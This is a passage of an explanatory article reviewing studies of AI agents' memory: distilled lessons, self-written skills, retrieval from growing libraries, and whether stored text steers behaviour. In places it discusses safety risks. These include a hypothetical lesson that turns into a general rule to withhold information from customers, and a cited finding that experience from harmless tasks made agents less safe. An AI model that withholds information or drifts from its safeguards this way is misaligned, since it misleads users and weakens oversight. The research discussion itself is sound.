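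The other test used the household, shopping and app-using tasks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52 per cent of tasks with no memory and 91 per cent with all the stored episodes in its prompt. When given lessons distilled from the same episodes, it completed 57 per cent with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 69 with Agent Workflow Memory and 75 with ACE, which maintains a growing playbook of short entries. But on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE's lessons, at 74 per cent against 70 for the best set of episodes.

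According to the paper's tables, the "raw" episodes in these agent tasks had also been summarised, and for AppWorld a model had rewritten each trajectory as prose to save space. The comparison is therefore between accounts of single attempts and lessons merged across many attempts. It gives a strong reason to doubt the value of merging, but a weaker reason to doubt a system that writes a few lessons about one task and does not revise them.

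### Skills that models write for themselves

Skills are longer and more structured than lessons, and researchers have compared skills written by models with skills supplied by people. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 professional tasks under up to three conditions. In the first, the agent had no skills. In the second, it could find and load skills that human contributors had curated for that kind of work. In the third, the self-generated condition, the agent wrote its own skills with a tool from Anthropic and then solved the task with only those.

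| Agent and model | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All the figures are changes in the pass rate compared with having no skills. An earlier version of the benchmark has been cited for a loss of only 1.3 points from self-generated skills. The difference between that figure and the current losses is not evidence of a trend, because the current losses were measured with the present set of tasks, these three pairings and this authoring tool, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each. A sound comparison would change one of them at a time.

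The losses also reflect more than the quality of the writing. In the trajectories, Li and colleagues found some skills that were confidently wrong, some that the agent never discovered after writing them, and cases where writing the skills took effort away from solving the task. The agents also wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they had no trajectory to learn from. The result shows that a model can't reliably help itself by writing skills in advance, but it is weaker evidence about lessons distilled from experience.

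Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate writing skills from using them more cleanly in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, which introduces a benchmark called SkillGenBench. Six models used five methods to write skills from code repositories and documents, and a single model, MiniMax-2.5, then tried to use them. Because the same model always uses the skills, differences between writers must come from what they wrote. These differences can be large. With a method called EvoSkill, MiniMax-2.5 solved 20.3 per cent of tasks using GPT-5's skills and 10.2 per cent using Kimi K2.5's.

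On average, none of the methods helped much. The fixed model solved 13.8 per cent of the code-repository tasks with no skill and between 10.8 and 14.4 per cent with generated skills. On document tasks, it solved 23.4 per cent with no skill and between 21.4 and 25.0 per cent with generated ones. Individual scores have margins of about 5 points, so these averages are hard to distinguish from no effect. Better skills could have helped, since the researchers had kept only tasks that a model could pass with a reference skill refined through repeated testing. SkillGenBench's catalogue of errors doesn't always separate mistakes in the written procedure from mistakes in carrying it out. Its skills also come from documents and code, not from an agent's own attempts.

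### Good lessons do help

A defender of learned memory can fairly argue that many of these results reflect bad methods of writing lessons. Agents with fixed weights can use good written advice. In SkillsBench, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of agent software and model, and every combination improved. The size of the gain is probably inflated, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference, but it is hard to dispute that the skills helped.

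Good advice doesn't have to come from people, either. ReasoningBank's 8.3-point gain on WebArena came from lessons that the agent had written about its own attempts. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini also did better with any of the three kinds of lesson than with no memory, though the episodes helped more. The early peaks in the consolidation experiments are further evidence that models can write useful lessons, although performance fell later as the models kept revising them.

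The way a person or model writes advice affects how much it helps. Li and colleagues found that compact skills added 19.0 points and comprehensive ones only 0.7. Even curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of those cases, the skill prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, or displaced a better strategy the agent would have used by default. The writers had left out when *not* to apply the procedure, the same omission that spoiled the lessons about heat and frames.

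### A bad lesson still changes behaviour

The pass rate is the wrong measure of steering, because a lesson can steer an agent into failure as well as success.

Zhang and colleagues show this directly with a library that Agent Workflow Memory built from 128 successful shopping trajectories. One of its eight entries was advice to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no explanation of what counted as suitable. With the full library, GPT-5.4-mini turned pages 421 times over 50 shopping sessions and made a perfect purchase in 7 of them. Without that entry, it turned pages 181 times and made 14 perfect purchases. GPT-5-mini's page-turning fell by a similar proportion. The team ran each version only once, but a drop of more than half in both models is substantial. The result also passes the skeptic's removal test, since deleting the text removed much of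 the habit.

Scores below the no-memory baseline support the same conclusion. A model that ignored its lessons should do about as well as it does without them. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy changed by fewer than 4 points, so most of any larger fall has to come from the content of the lessons rather than from the distraction of extra text. An automatic search for better prompts recovered some of the lost accuracy with instructions for the solver to distrust its memory.

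A low value for P(W) therefore means that an agent learns less of what it should, but it doesn't protect the agent from errors in its library. Some errors do make a lesson less influential, though. In a library built by ExpeL, the rule with the most votes after 200 updates had begun as specific guidance about examining one object with another, but by then it amounted to advice to do whatever advances the current subgoal. An agent already does that, so the rule can hardly change its behavior.

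Dropping a lesson's conditions has the opposite effect, and is a bigger problem for the skeptic. Suppose the customer-service agent's library says "in refund chats, don't bring up deadlines the customer hasn't asked about". If a later revision removes "in refund chats", the lesson becomes a general instruction to withhold information, and the agent could fail the transfer test because of careless editing alone. The faulty lessons in these experiments concern grids, kitchens and shopping pages, so they don't show whether advice bearing on honesty would spread in this way. A model might restore the missing condition from its training, or refuse to follow the broader rule.

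Repeated rewriting also makes it hard for any lesson to last. In one ALFWorld run, a single update replaced 50 lessons with one. A bad rule in such a library could vanish as easily as a good one, which supports the skeptic's case on the duration test. Rewriting can also multiply a rule for no good reason. In the library that GPT-5-nano revised 200 times, 21 of the 38 entries opened with advice to light targets with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved examining something under a lamp. A library that only adds lessons avoids both problems, but it keeps its bad lessons indefinitely, and their influence depends on how often the agent retrieves them.

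## Finding the right lesson as the library grows

The next step after writing a lesson is retrieving it, which succeeds with probability P(R | W). A library of ten lessons can go into the prompt whole, but with a thousand, a retriever has to pick a handful, and each new lesson is another it could pick by mistake.

### Two ways to choose

The cheaper way is similarity search, which scores the embedding of the new task against that of every stored item, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

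sim(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q and v are the embeddings of the task and a stored item. The dot product q · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. The system ranks the library by score and copies the top k items into the prompt.

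A high similarity score means two texts are about similar things, which doesn't guarantee that the lesson applies. "Where is my refund?" and "I don't want a refund, I want a replacement" are close in topic but call for different advice. Unless the system sets a minimum score, the search always returns something, so a failed search tends to put a wrong lesson in the prompt, where it can still steer the agent.

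The other way is to let the model choose. Many coding agents show the model the name and a short description of each skill and let it decide which files to open. The model can then judge whether a skill applies, but it can also decide that none does and continue without help.

The menu is also text in the prompt. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate skills, describes a study in which an agent failed some tasks with a library that it had completed without one, even though it had not opened any skill. The study ran each task once per condition, so chance may explain some of these failures. If the effect is real, a bad rule in a one-line description could reach every run, much as a rule in an always-loaded file does.

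### Why near-duplicates matter more than numbers

A hypothetical example shows how size and similarity combine. Suppose one lesson is right for a task, and each of the n others in the library independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring higher by accident. A system that retrieves only the top lesson then finds the right one with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent with 10 others, 37 per cent with 100 and practically zero with 1,000.

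Retrieving five items helps while the library is small, because the right lesson reaches the prompt as long as fewer than five others outscore it. With 100 others this is almost certain, but with 1,000, ten outscore it on average, and the chance that it reaches the prompt drops to about 3 per cent.

The risk of retrieving the wrong lesson depends roughly on the number of other lessons multiplied by each one's chance of outscoring the right one. A thousand lessons about train tickets do no harm to a search for advice on refunds, because their chance of outscoring the right lesson is close to zero. Forty more lessons about refunds could do a lot of harm. An agent that writes up to three lessons after every task, and mostly gets tasks of a few kinds, will accumulate many lessons on the same topics.

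Some of the lessons competing for retrieval will give the same advice in different words, and then it doesn't matter which one is retrieved. The harm comes from lessons that look alike but recommend different things. Experiments that accept only one stored lesson as correct can count an equivalent lesson as an error, and so overstate how much a growing library harms the agent's work.

### What the size sweep measured

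The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* calls one experiment the clearest controlled test of library size. The experiment tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on synthetic skills in areas such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each model read a list of the names and descriptions of every skill in the library, along with a request that matched one of them. It was asked only to reply with that skill's identifier, not to carry out the task.

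The experiment tested a formula for the share of correct choices, motivated by psychological research on how people choose among many options:

ACC ≈ α / (1 + (|S|/κ)^γ) − ε · I(S)

|S| is the number of skills in the library and α is the accuracy with a small one. The capacity threshold κ is the size at which the first term has fallen to half of α, and γ controls how steeply it falls. I(S) measures how similar the skills are to each other, and ε sets how much that similarity costs.

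Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent with up to 20 skills, then fell steadily beyond 30, to about 20 per cent at 200. The fitted threshold was about 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o, so the stronger model had no advantage on this measure.

The survey reports a much smaller drop in accuracy for the same experiment, with 96 to 98 per cent at 16 to 32 skills, 92 at 64, 78 at 128 and 64 at 256. The experiment's own write-up lists none of those sizes, and its largest library had 200 skills. With GPT-4o-mini's fitted values, the formula gives a little over 60 per cent at 64 skills and about 35 per cent at 128. The survey's numbers shouldn't be used unless they come from another version of the work.

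In the write-up's fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini, accuracy falls gradually, from roughly 90 per cent at 20 skills to 72 at 50, 45 at 100 and 20 at 200. The write-up describes the decline as a phase transition, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then drops sharply, but the curve has no obvious point where a sharp drop begins, and the threshold only marks where the decline is halfway done.

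The slope is also hard to attribute to size alone. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five variants each, so a library of 200 contained every variant. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five variants would score 20 per cent, which is about what both models scored. The requests were supposed to identify a single skill, so the match may be a coincidence. Even if it is, larger libraries in this test also had more near-duplicates, and the fitted curve left out the similarity term, so κ includes any loss of accuracy caused by similarity.

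### Separating size from similarity

A second part of the experiment deliberately varied how similar the skills were. Each base skill, such as one that adds numbers, was given zero, one or two competitors, which had similar descriptions but did something else, such as computing an average.

Both models chose correctly every time from 20 distinct skills. When ten pairs of similar skills replaced these, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 per cent, even though the library was the same size. With ten base skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o was right 70 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37 per cent. The stronger model's advantage here suggests that better models may tolerate more overlap.

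This is good evidence that similarity hurts by itself. It doesn't show that size is harmless, because the libraries without competitors had at most 20 skills. Settling that would require running the test with 200 skills that are all clearly different.

Other experiments suggest that unrelated skills also hurt performance somewhat. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each containing one suitable skill and otherwise filled with randomly chosen ones. Performance fell mostly between 1 and 10 skills and changed little after that. When a model failed in the larger libraries, it had usually opened no skill at all rather than a wrong one, perhaps because none seemed relevant enough.

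*SkillCoach* (2026) combined both kinds of distraction. It kept the right skills available and added two unrelated ones and three that looked suitable but didn't apply. Performance fell for most agents, even with only five additions. A small library can evidently be hard to search if its contents are confusing enough.

Choosing the wrong skill doesn't always spoil the task, however. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports what share of the skills an agent consulted had been marked by annotators as right for the task. For a Gemini model, this precision fell from 16.9 to 0.7 per cent as the pool grew, while its success rate stayed at roughly 36 to 39 per cent. Precision can fall because an agent misses the right skill or because it also opens many others, so it doesn't show how badly the agent searched. But the flat success rate shows that selection accuracy is a poor proxy for how well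 an agent works. Other skills may have worked just as well, or the agent may have needed none.

### From five skills to 34,000

The most realistic test so far covers the whole process of choosing skills, searching for them and doing the work. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories for *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* and gave three models 84 tasks from SkillsBench. The benchmark's own skills are closely tailored to its tasks. For example, one task is to find the days on which certain rivers flooded, and its three skills provide the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

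The researchers made the conditions harder in steps. They first told the agent to load all the tailored skills, then let it decide which to load. Next they hid the tailored skills in the large pool, from which the agent retrieved five skills, and finally they removed the tailored skills from the pool. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
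|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, all loaded on instruction | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Tailored skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Search in the pool, tailored skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search in the pool, tailored skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Liu and colleagues also tested a condition that falls between the second and third rows. They gave the agent the tailored skills along with distracting ones, five skills in all, so it didn't need to search. Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2 to 43.5 per cent, while Qwen's rose slightly, from 31.6 to 33.7.

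Tailored skills raised Claude's score by 20 points when it had to load them, while general skills from the pool raised it by 3. The 17-point difference can be roughly broken down by condition. The benefit fell by about 4 points when Claude could decide for itself whether to load the skills, and by about 8 more when distracting skills appeared beside the right ones. It fell by another 3 or so when Claude had to search the pool, and by the last 2 when the tailored skills were removed. Most of the loss therefore occurred when Claude already had the right skills in front of it. With distractors present, it loaded all the right skills in only 31 per cent of runs.

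The other two models lost their benefit at different steps. Kimi did as well when it could choose which skills to load as when it had to load everything. Its biggest loss, nearly 14 points, came when the tailored skills were removed from the pool, which leaves fewer useful skills to find but doesn't make the search harder. Qwen lost almost 10 points as soon as it could choose, then another 7 when the tailored skills were removed.

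Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower with only general skills than with no skills, and Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but the differences are 2 points and less than 1 point. Each score rests on 252 runs, so its standard error is roughly 3 points even if all the runs are independent. The same caution applies to Claude's 3-point gain. The last two rows of the table support the conclusion that the benefit had nearly vanished.

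The team also measured the search alone, by the share of a task's tailored skills that appeared in the results. A single similarity search on the task description found 47.0 per cent of them in its top five results. This search is the closest to the one a lesson library such as ReasoningBank uses, although ReasoningBank compares new tasks with old tasks, which may be easier to match. When Claude could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, it found 65.5 per cent. Extending the list to ten results raised this only to 68.3 per cent, so most of the skills missing from the top five were not in the next five either.

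Much of this evidence applies only partly to lessons. An agent that doesn't open a skill file misses the whole procedure, but ReasoningBank puts retrieved lessons directly into the prompt, so the agent always loads them. The losses from searching therefore apply to lessons more directly than the losses from choosing do.

### When helpful skills get lost among others

The experiment by Liu and colleagues used one very large pool, so it doesn't show what happens as a library grows. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, started with small sets of skills they knew were helpful and expanded the library to 202. The main effect, which they call skill shadowing, is that the agent picks wrong skills more often as the library grows.

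Their method splits a fall in the pass rate into two parts. A made-up case shows the idea. With a small library, an agent picks the helpful skill in 90 per cent of runs, passing 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. Its overall pass rate is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

With a large library, the agent picks the helpful skill in only 70 per cent of runs. If nothing else changes, its pass rate falls from 76 to 68 per cent because of shadowing. If the longer prompt also makes the agent worse at using the helpful skill, so that it passes 75 per cent of the runs in which it picks that skill, the overall pass rate falls by another 3.5 points. Song and Wei call this further drop context overhead.

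With 202 skills, the actual pass rate was 21 points lower than with the helpful set alone. According to Zhang's review, the estimated effect was 14 points for shadowing (95 per cent interval 6 to 26) and 7 points for context overhead (−13 to 25). Song and Wei conclude that wrong selection is the main bottleneck and that context overhead is small. The interval for shadowing supports a real effect of selection, but the interval for context overhead is too wide to show that its effect is small, since it includes values above 14 points.

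The size of the drop also depends on how they chose the cases. They kept only 38 combinations of task and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, in which every supplied skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Zhang points out that the paper doesn't specify whether they used separate runs to choose the cases and to measure the drop. If they used the same runs for both, some of the drop would have occurred anyway, for the same reason that GPT-5.4's perfect scores on 19 puzzles were likely to drop on a repeat.

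Even if the runs were separate, this design would have another limitation. The tasks stayed the same while the library grew, and the original skills already covered them, so the added skills could easily interfere but had almost no chance to help. In practice, an agent's library grows because the agent has met new kinds of task, and some of those will come up again. Song and Wei measured the harm a larger library can do, but not how much the added skills help when those tasks recur.

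### Large libraries are often worse libraries

A library can also get worse as it grows. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects that build up as an agent adds, reuses and patches its skills. These defects may harm later retrieval, or the way skills combine, even if every skill still works on its own. One skill might depend on a program that has since changed, while another might have a description so broad that it turns up in half of all searches.

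If defects accumulate in this way, a library that grows from 50 skills to 500 may also contain a larger share of faulty ones. If the agent's success then falls, researchers can't determine whether size or defects caused the drop just by testing the library as it ages. They could separate the two effects by adding only skills they have checked, or by keeping the number of skills fixed and replacing sound ones with defective ones.

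Whether size or poor upkeep is to blame matters for the skeptic, because a developer can fix poor upkeep, but if size is to blame, every library will eventually lose its influence on the agent. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues blame poor upkeep. They attribute worse retrieval, irrelevant skills in the prompt and stalled performance to libraries that keep growing while nobody removes skills based on their results.

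Maintaining the library has its own risks. Merging damaged the lessons in the consolidation experiments, though having a model merge near-duplicates is the obvious way to remove them. Deleting lessons that don't help avoids rewriting the others, but it requires a reliable record of which lessons helped, which an agent that judges its own attempts may not have.

### Better ways to search

One remedy is to choose in stages. In the experiment with synthetic skills, hierarchical routing had the model first pick a group of related skills and then a skill within that group. With libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 per cent to about 84, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72. Each decision involved fewer options, and the model compared similar skills side by side.

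These groups were unusually tidy because the libraries consisted of sets of three near-synonyms. Some of the errors that routing prevented would also have been harmless. One set included "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and a model that chose the second when the answer key had the first could still have done the job well.

Another remedy is to store how skills depend on each other. An agent asked to put a cheap kettle in a basket may first have to log in, but a similarity search is unlikely to find the login skill because the request doesn't resemble a text about passwords. A graph that links the login skill to the basket skill can retrieve both. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, one such system, Graph of Skills, maintained performance with 200 to 2,000 skills while putting less text in the prompt. The survey adds that results for the various remedies are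 not yet comparable because they don't come from a shared test setup.

Better descriptions also help. In an experiment with 26,262 skills, described in Zhang's review, researchers added notes on when each skill does *not* apply. Retrieval improved, and average task success rose by 3.62 points. A lesson that omits these conditions can therefore be harder to find and easier to misapply.

An agent can also rework the skills it retrieves. Liu and colleagues had agents attempt the task, judge which retrieved skills had been useful, and write a new set for a second attempt. When the tailored skills were in the pool, this raised Claude's score from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent and Qwen's from 26.7 to 30.8, but Kimi's fell from 33.5 to 26.7. When the tailored skills were absent, Claude gained nothing. Reworking can make a partly relevant skill more useful, but it seems to add little when the search has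 found nothing relevant.

A last option is to load fewer skills. In another experiment that Zhang reviews, a filter called SkillApt decided whether the best match was worth loading. It loaded a skill in 31.5 per cent of cases, and accuracy was 83.8 per cent, the same as when the agent always loaded one. The test had only 111 usable cases, and the effects of helpful and harmful skills may have cancelled out. The result still suggests that many retrieved skills had little effect on accuracy.

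### Whether growth has a ceiling

A larger library could instead make retrieval more useful, because a new task is more likely to have a close match. *Memento-Skills* (2026) argues this for an agent that writes and improves its own skills. The agent began with five skills. It had 41 after learning on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools, and 235 after learning on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight academic fields. The paper's argument depends on a coverage radius, roughly how far a new task can be from the nearest stored skill. As skills fill the embedding space, the radius shrinks and the agent's performance should approach what perfectly matched skills would allow.

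This argument is compatible with the evidence on confusion. Adding skills brings the nearest one closer to the task, but it also brings the second-nearest closer to the nearest, which makes the two easier to confuse. An agent gains from new skills while its library still has gaps and loses when they mostly resemble ones it already has. There is a hint of both effects in the synthetic experiment, where accuracy rose slightly between 5 and 20 skills before falling.

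Each new skill also tends to improve coverage less as the library grows. If skills spread evenly through a space with d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of skills. In ten dimensions, going from 5 skills to 235 reduces that distance by about a third, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many skills. Real skills form clusters, so the numbers will differ, but the first skill in an empty region will nearly always add more coverage than the fiftieth in a crowded one.

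*The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the largest study of selection, also points to a gradual decline. According to The Brief's summary, it covered 15 models, 1,141 skills and more than three million decisions, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of library size. On such a curve, accuracy drops by the same number of points each time the library doubles, whether from 10 skills to 20 or from 500 to 1,000, and there is no size at which selection suddenly fails. Optimising the libraries also raised success on one benchmark from 49.3 to 61.6 per cent, which suggests that size alone does not set the limit.

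The experiments support the claim that in an unmaintained library, each added item tends to bring less benefit than the one before, and some additions do net harm. The experiments don't support a fixed maximum, such as 90 skills, because the point at which growth stops helping depends on the model, the search method and how much the items overlap.

For the safety worry, how often a particular note reaches the prompt matters more. In the earlier made-up example, a note that appeared in 2 per cent of runs raised the rate of an unwanted tendency from 1 run in 1,000 to about 11. A note would appear that often if 50 items competed equally for one place in the prompt. With 1,000 items competing equally, it would appear in 0.1 per cent of runs and the tendency in only about 1.5 runs in 1,000, so growth would remove most of the note's effect.

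That protection depends on the note staying rare. If the library's 1,000 items come to include 20 versions of it, a version again appears in 2 per cent of runs. An agent is more likely to see advice that several near-duplicates share, even though they make any one exact lesson harder to find.

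## Whether behaviour depends on what a lesson says

A lesson that has reached the prompt still has to change what the agent sets out to do, which happens with probability P(U | W, R). One way to test this is to alter the lesson and see whether the agent behaves differently.

Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind. They define experience faithfulness as the extent to which the experience in an agent's prompt causes its behaviour. Faithful behaviour need not be good, since an agent can faithfully follow terrible advice. They found that agents depend heavily on raw experience but often seem to disregard lessons. If that is right, it greatly strengthens the skeptic's case, because text that an agent disregards can't give it a disposition.

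### How the experiment worked

The researchers kept the agent and task the same and changed only the stored text in the prompt. They either removed a section or applied one of five interventions.

| Intervention | Effect on a trajectory | Effect on a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keeps the heading, deletes the steps | Keeps the heading, deletes the advice |
| Shuffle | Puts the steps in random order | Not used |
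| Corrupt | Not used | Damages parts of the wording |
| Irrelevant | Substitutes a trajectory from an unrelated task | Substitutes general remarks on another subject |
| Filler | Not used | Substitutes strings of symbols, such as rows of asterisks |

Comparing these conditions helps explain why a lesson works. If the kettle agent does as well with an empty heading as with its advice about stock, the advice wasn't helping. If it does as well with rows of asterisks, it may benefit from any block of text in that position. The team didn't shuffle lessons, because a list of tips has no essential order.

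They applied the interventions to ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system in which a team of agents shares one store of trajectories and lessons. The 13 models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used nine benchmarks: four sets of questions about facts, science and engineering; two sets of maths problems; the simulated house ALFWorld; and the web environments WebArena and WebShop. They tested each memory system on only some benchmarks and with only some models.

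### Agents relied more on trajectories

The contrast between trajectories and lessons was clearest in ALFWorld. With Qwen3-235B, a G-Memory team completed 78.4 per cent of the 134 tasks. Its success rate fell to 47.8 per cent when the researchers replaced its reference trajectories with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6 per cent, or one task fewer, when they replaced its lessons with symbols. With GPT-5.2, the success rate fell from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent when the researchers merely shuffled the steps of trajectories the team had collected itself.

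ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet showed a similar pattern on most tasks, though the two kinds of experience mattered about equally on the science and engineering questions. Across six Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models succeeded more often, but interventions on the lessons still had little effect. In ExpeL, the model that uses the lessons also writes them, so the larger models presumably had better lessons. Zhao and colleagues infer that poorly written lessons can't fully explain the small effect.

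The interventions weren't equally harsh, however. In the paper's example of an irrelevant trajectory, an agent asked where Clara Novello's father was born looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this would fail. The irrelevant lessons were remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", which recommend no action. Corruption was also mild, at least in the example, where error markers replace a few words and the advice remains easy to understand. An agent could read these lessons carefully and still have no reason to act differently.

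The Empty intervention is a fairer comparison because it deletes the content in both cases. It too reduced success much more when applied to trajectories than to lessons, which is good evidence that the trajectories contributed more to success. But a trajectory also shows the agent how to format its actions, so some of that contribution may have little to do with learning from experience.

None of the interventions gave the agent a lesson with the opposite advice. For the kettle, that would mean replacing "filter out unavailable items" with "include unavailable items" and counting how often the agent tried to buy something out of stock. Unlike deleting a lesson, which tests whether the agent needed it, this swap would test whether lessons can steer an agent.

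### Lessons that help whatever their content

An agent given both lessons and trajectories might neglect the lessons because the trajectories are more useful. ReasoningBank allows a cleaner test because it supplies only lessons. Zhao and colleagues ran it on four parts of WebArena, which involve a shop, a content-management system, a copy of Reddit and a map.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, made almost no difference and sometimes raised success slightly. Altering the content also had only small or inconsistent effects on two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro.

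An agent does worse when its lessons are removed but not when they are replaced with symbols, which is strange. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from superficial features, such as the presence of a text block. Another possibility is that it benefits from ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss, at every step, whether to use each item. If the researchers deleted that instruction along with the lessons but kept it with the symbols, the agent would have kept pausing to think only in the symbol condition. An experiment could test this by keeping the instruction and removing everything else.

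The test was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the lessons' content. The four parts of WebArena have between 106 and 187 tasks each, 584 in total. If lessons add about 8 points, as they did in ReasoningBank's original evaluation, 584 tasks are enough to detect the loss of the whole gain but not the loss of a quarter of it. The results therefore suggest that most of the benefit didn't depend on the content, though some of it may have.

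### Success can stay level while actions change

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour, but their main results are success rates, which can stay level when a lesson changes only the steps an agent takes. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to fix 99 bugs, with a store of 300 trajectories from bugs that an agent had already solved. The benchmark marks which stored trajectory is related to each bug, so the researchers could ensure that the agent received a relevant one. The agent fixed 23 bugs with no memory and 24 with the full related trajectory. But with the trajectory, the average run fell from about 70 turns to 50, the cost rose by 70 per cent because the trajectories were so long, and more of the agent's patches failed to apply.

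A prose summary of the related trajectory also left the score unchanged, at 23, but reduced the cost by 16 per cent. A summary of an unrelated trajectory reduced the cost by only 5 per cent. These were single runs, but three runs without memory differed in cost by less than 4 per cent, so the effect of the relevant summary is probably real. This suggests that the content of a summary can affect cost even when success doesn't change.

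Chen's team also measured how much of the stored text the agents used. They listed the file paths, function names and class names in the text, then checked which ones the agent later mentioned. They did not count any name the agent had also used when working on the same bug without memory.

| Stored text | Names in the text | Names the agent used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated summary | 8.9 | 0.3 | 3.4% |
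| Related raw trajectory | 67.7 | 18.1 | 27.2% |
| Related prose summary | 9.3 | 4.3 | 45.7% |
| REM's structured document | 11.0 | 7.5 | 69.1% |

The structured document is about 270 tokens long and is divided into locating the bug, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. Agents used a larger share of the names in condensed experience than in raw experience, the reverse of what one might expect from Zhao's results, although they used more names in total from the trajectory. Neither figure proves that the names caused the agent's actions, because an agent can mention a file without relying on the stored text. The measure also misses lessons that contain no file or function names, such as "check the stock before comparing prices".

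With REM itself, which adds details of the earlier fix when the agent gets into difficulty, the agent fixed 27.6 per cent of the bugs over three runs, compared with 24.9 per cent without memory. That difference could easily be due to chance. In single runs with stronger models, memory lowered the score. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 47 bugs without memory and 39 with the structured document. If repeated runs show a similar drop, then stored text can affect even a capable model that doesn't need it.

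Success on ordinary tasks also can't show whether an agent has changed what it refuses to do. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), from Zhao's research group, measured such changes directly and found that experience from harmless tasks could make agents less safe.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for why models appear to disregard lessons: the lessons are too vague or don't fit the task, the model relies more on other parts of its prompt, and the model can often do the task without the lessons.

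#### Lessons that mislead

The evidence for the first explanation consists of ReasoningBank tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. The researchers sorted these failures into three types: the lesson distracted the agent from the user's request, the agent relied on an assumption about the page that was no longer true, or the agent concluded too early that it had finished. Distraction accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of these failures with the two Qwen3 models, but 19 to 45 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

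The paper gives only percentages, but for Gemini these imply at least 84 such cases among the 584 tasks, or about one in seven. Some of these must be due to chance, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But in two of the three published examples, the agent refers to its lessons while explaining its actions.

In one of these, a user asks how much of a refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent retrieves a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is visible, and it answers from the list of orders. Without lessons, it opens the details and gives a different answer, which the evaluation counts as correct. That verdict is doubtful because another example in the paper dates the order in the second answer to May 2023. The case is therefore poor evidence that lessons lower success, but it does show that a lesson led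 the agent to skip a check.

In another example, the agent types "Anker chargers" into a shop's search box but doesn't submit the search. It sees no chargers among the products already on the page, applies a lesson about what to do when search results are missing, and tells the user there are none. Without lessons, it presses Enter and finds the chargers.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore lessons, because an ignored lesson can't distract an agent. Some lessons evidently do steer agents. They can help on one task and hurt on another, so their effects can cancel out in the average.

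#### Attention to other parts of the prompt

To test the second explanation, the team estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. They divided ExpeL's prompt into the system instruction, the lessons, the stored trajectories and the record of the current attempt. For each attention head h in layer l of the model, the method computes

IG_(h,l) = A_(h,l)ᵀ ⊙ |∂L/∂A_(h,l)|.

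A contains the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. L measures the model's error in predicting its own output, and the derivative ∂L/∂A shows how sensitive that error is to a small change in attention. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplication of corresponding entries. A part of the prompt scores highly if the model attends to it and changing that attention would change the output.

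In Qwen3 models working in ALFWorld, the lessons had low scores in every layer. Stored trajectories had moderate scores, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards their immediate context.

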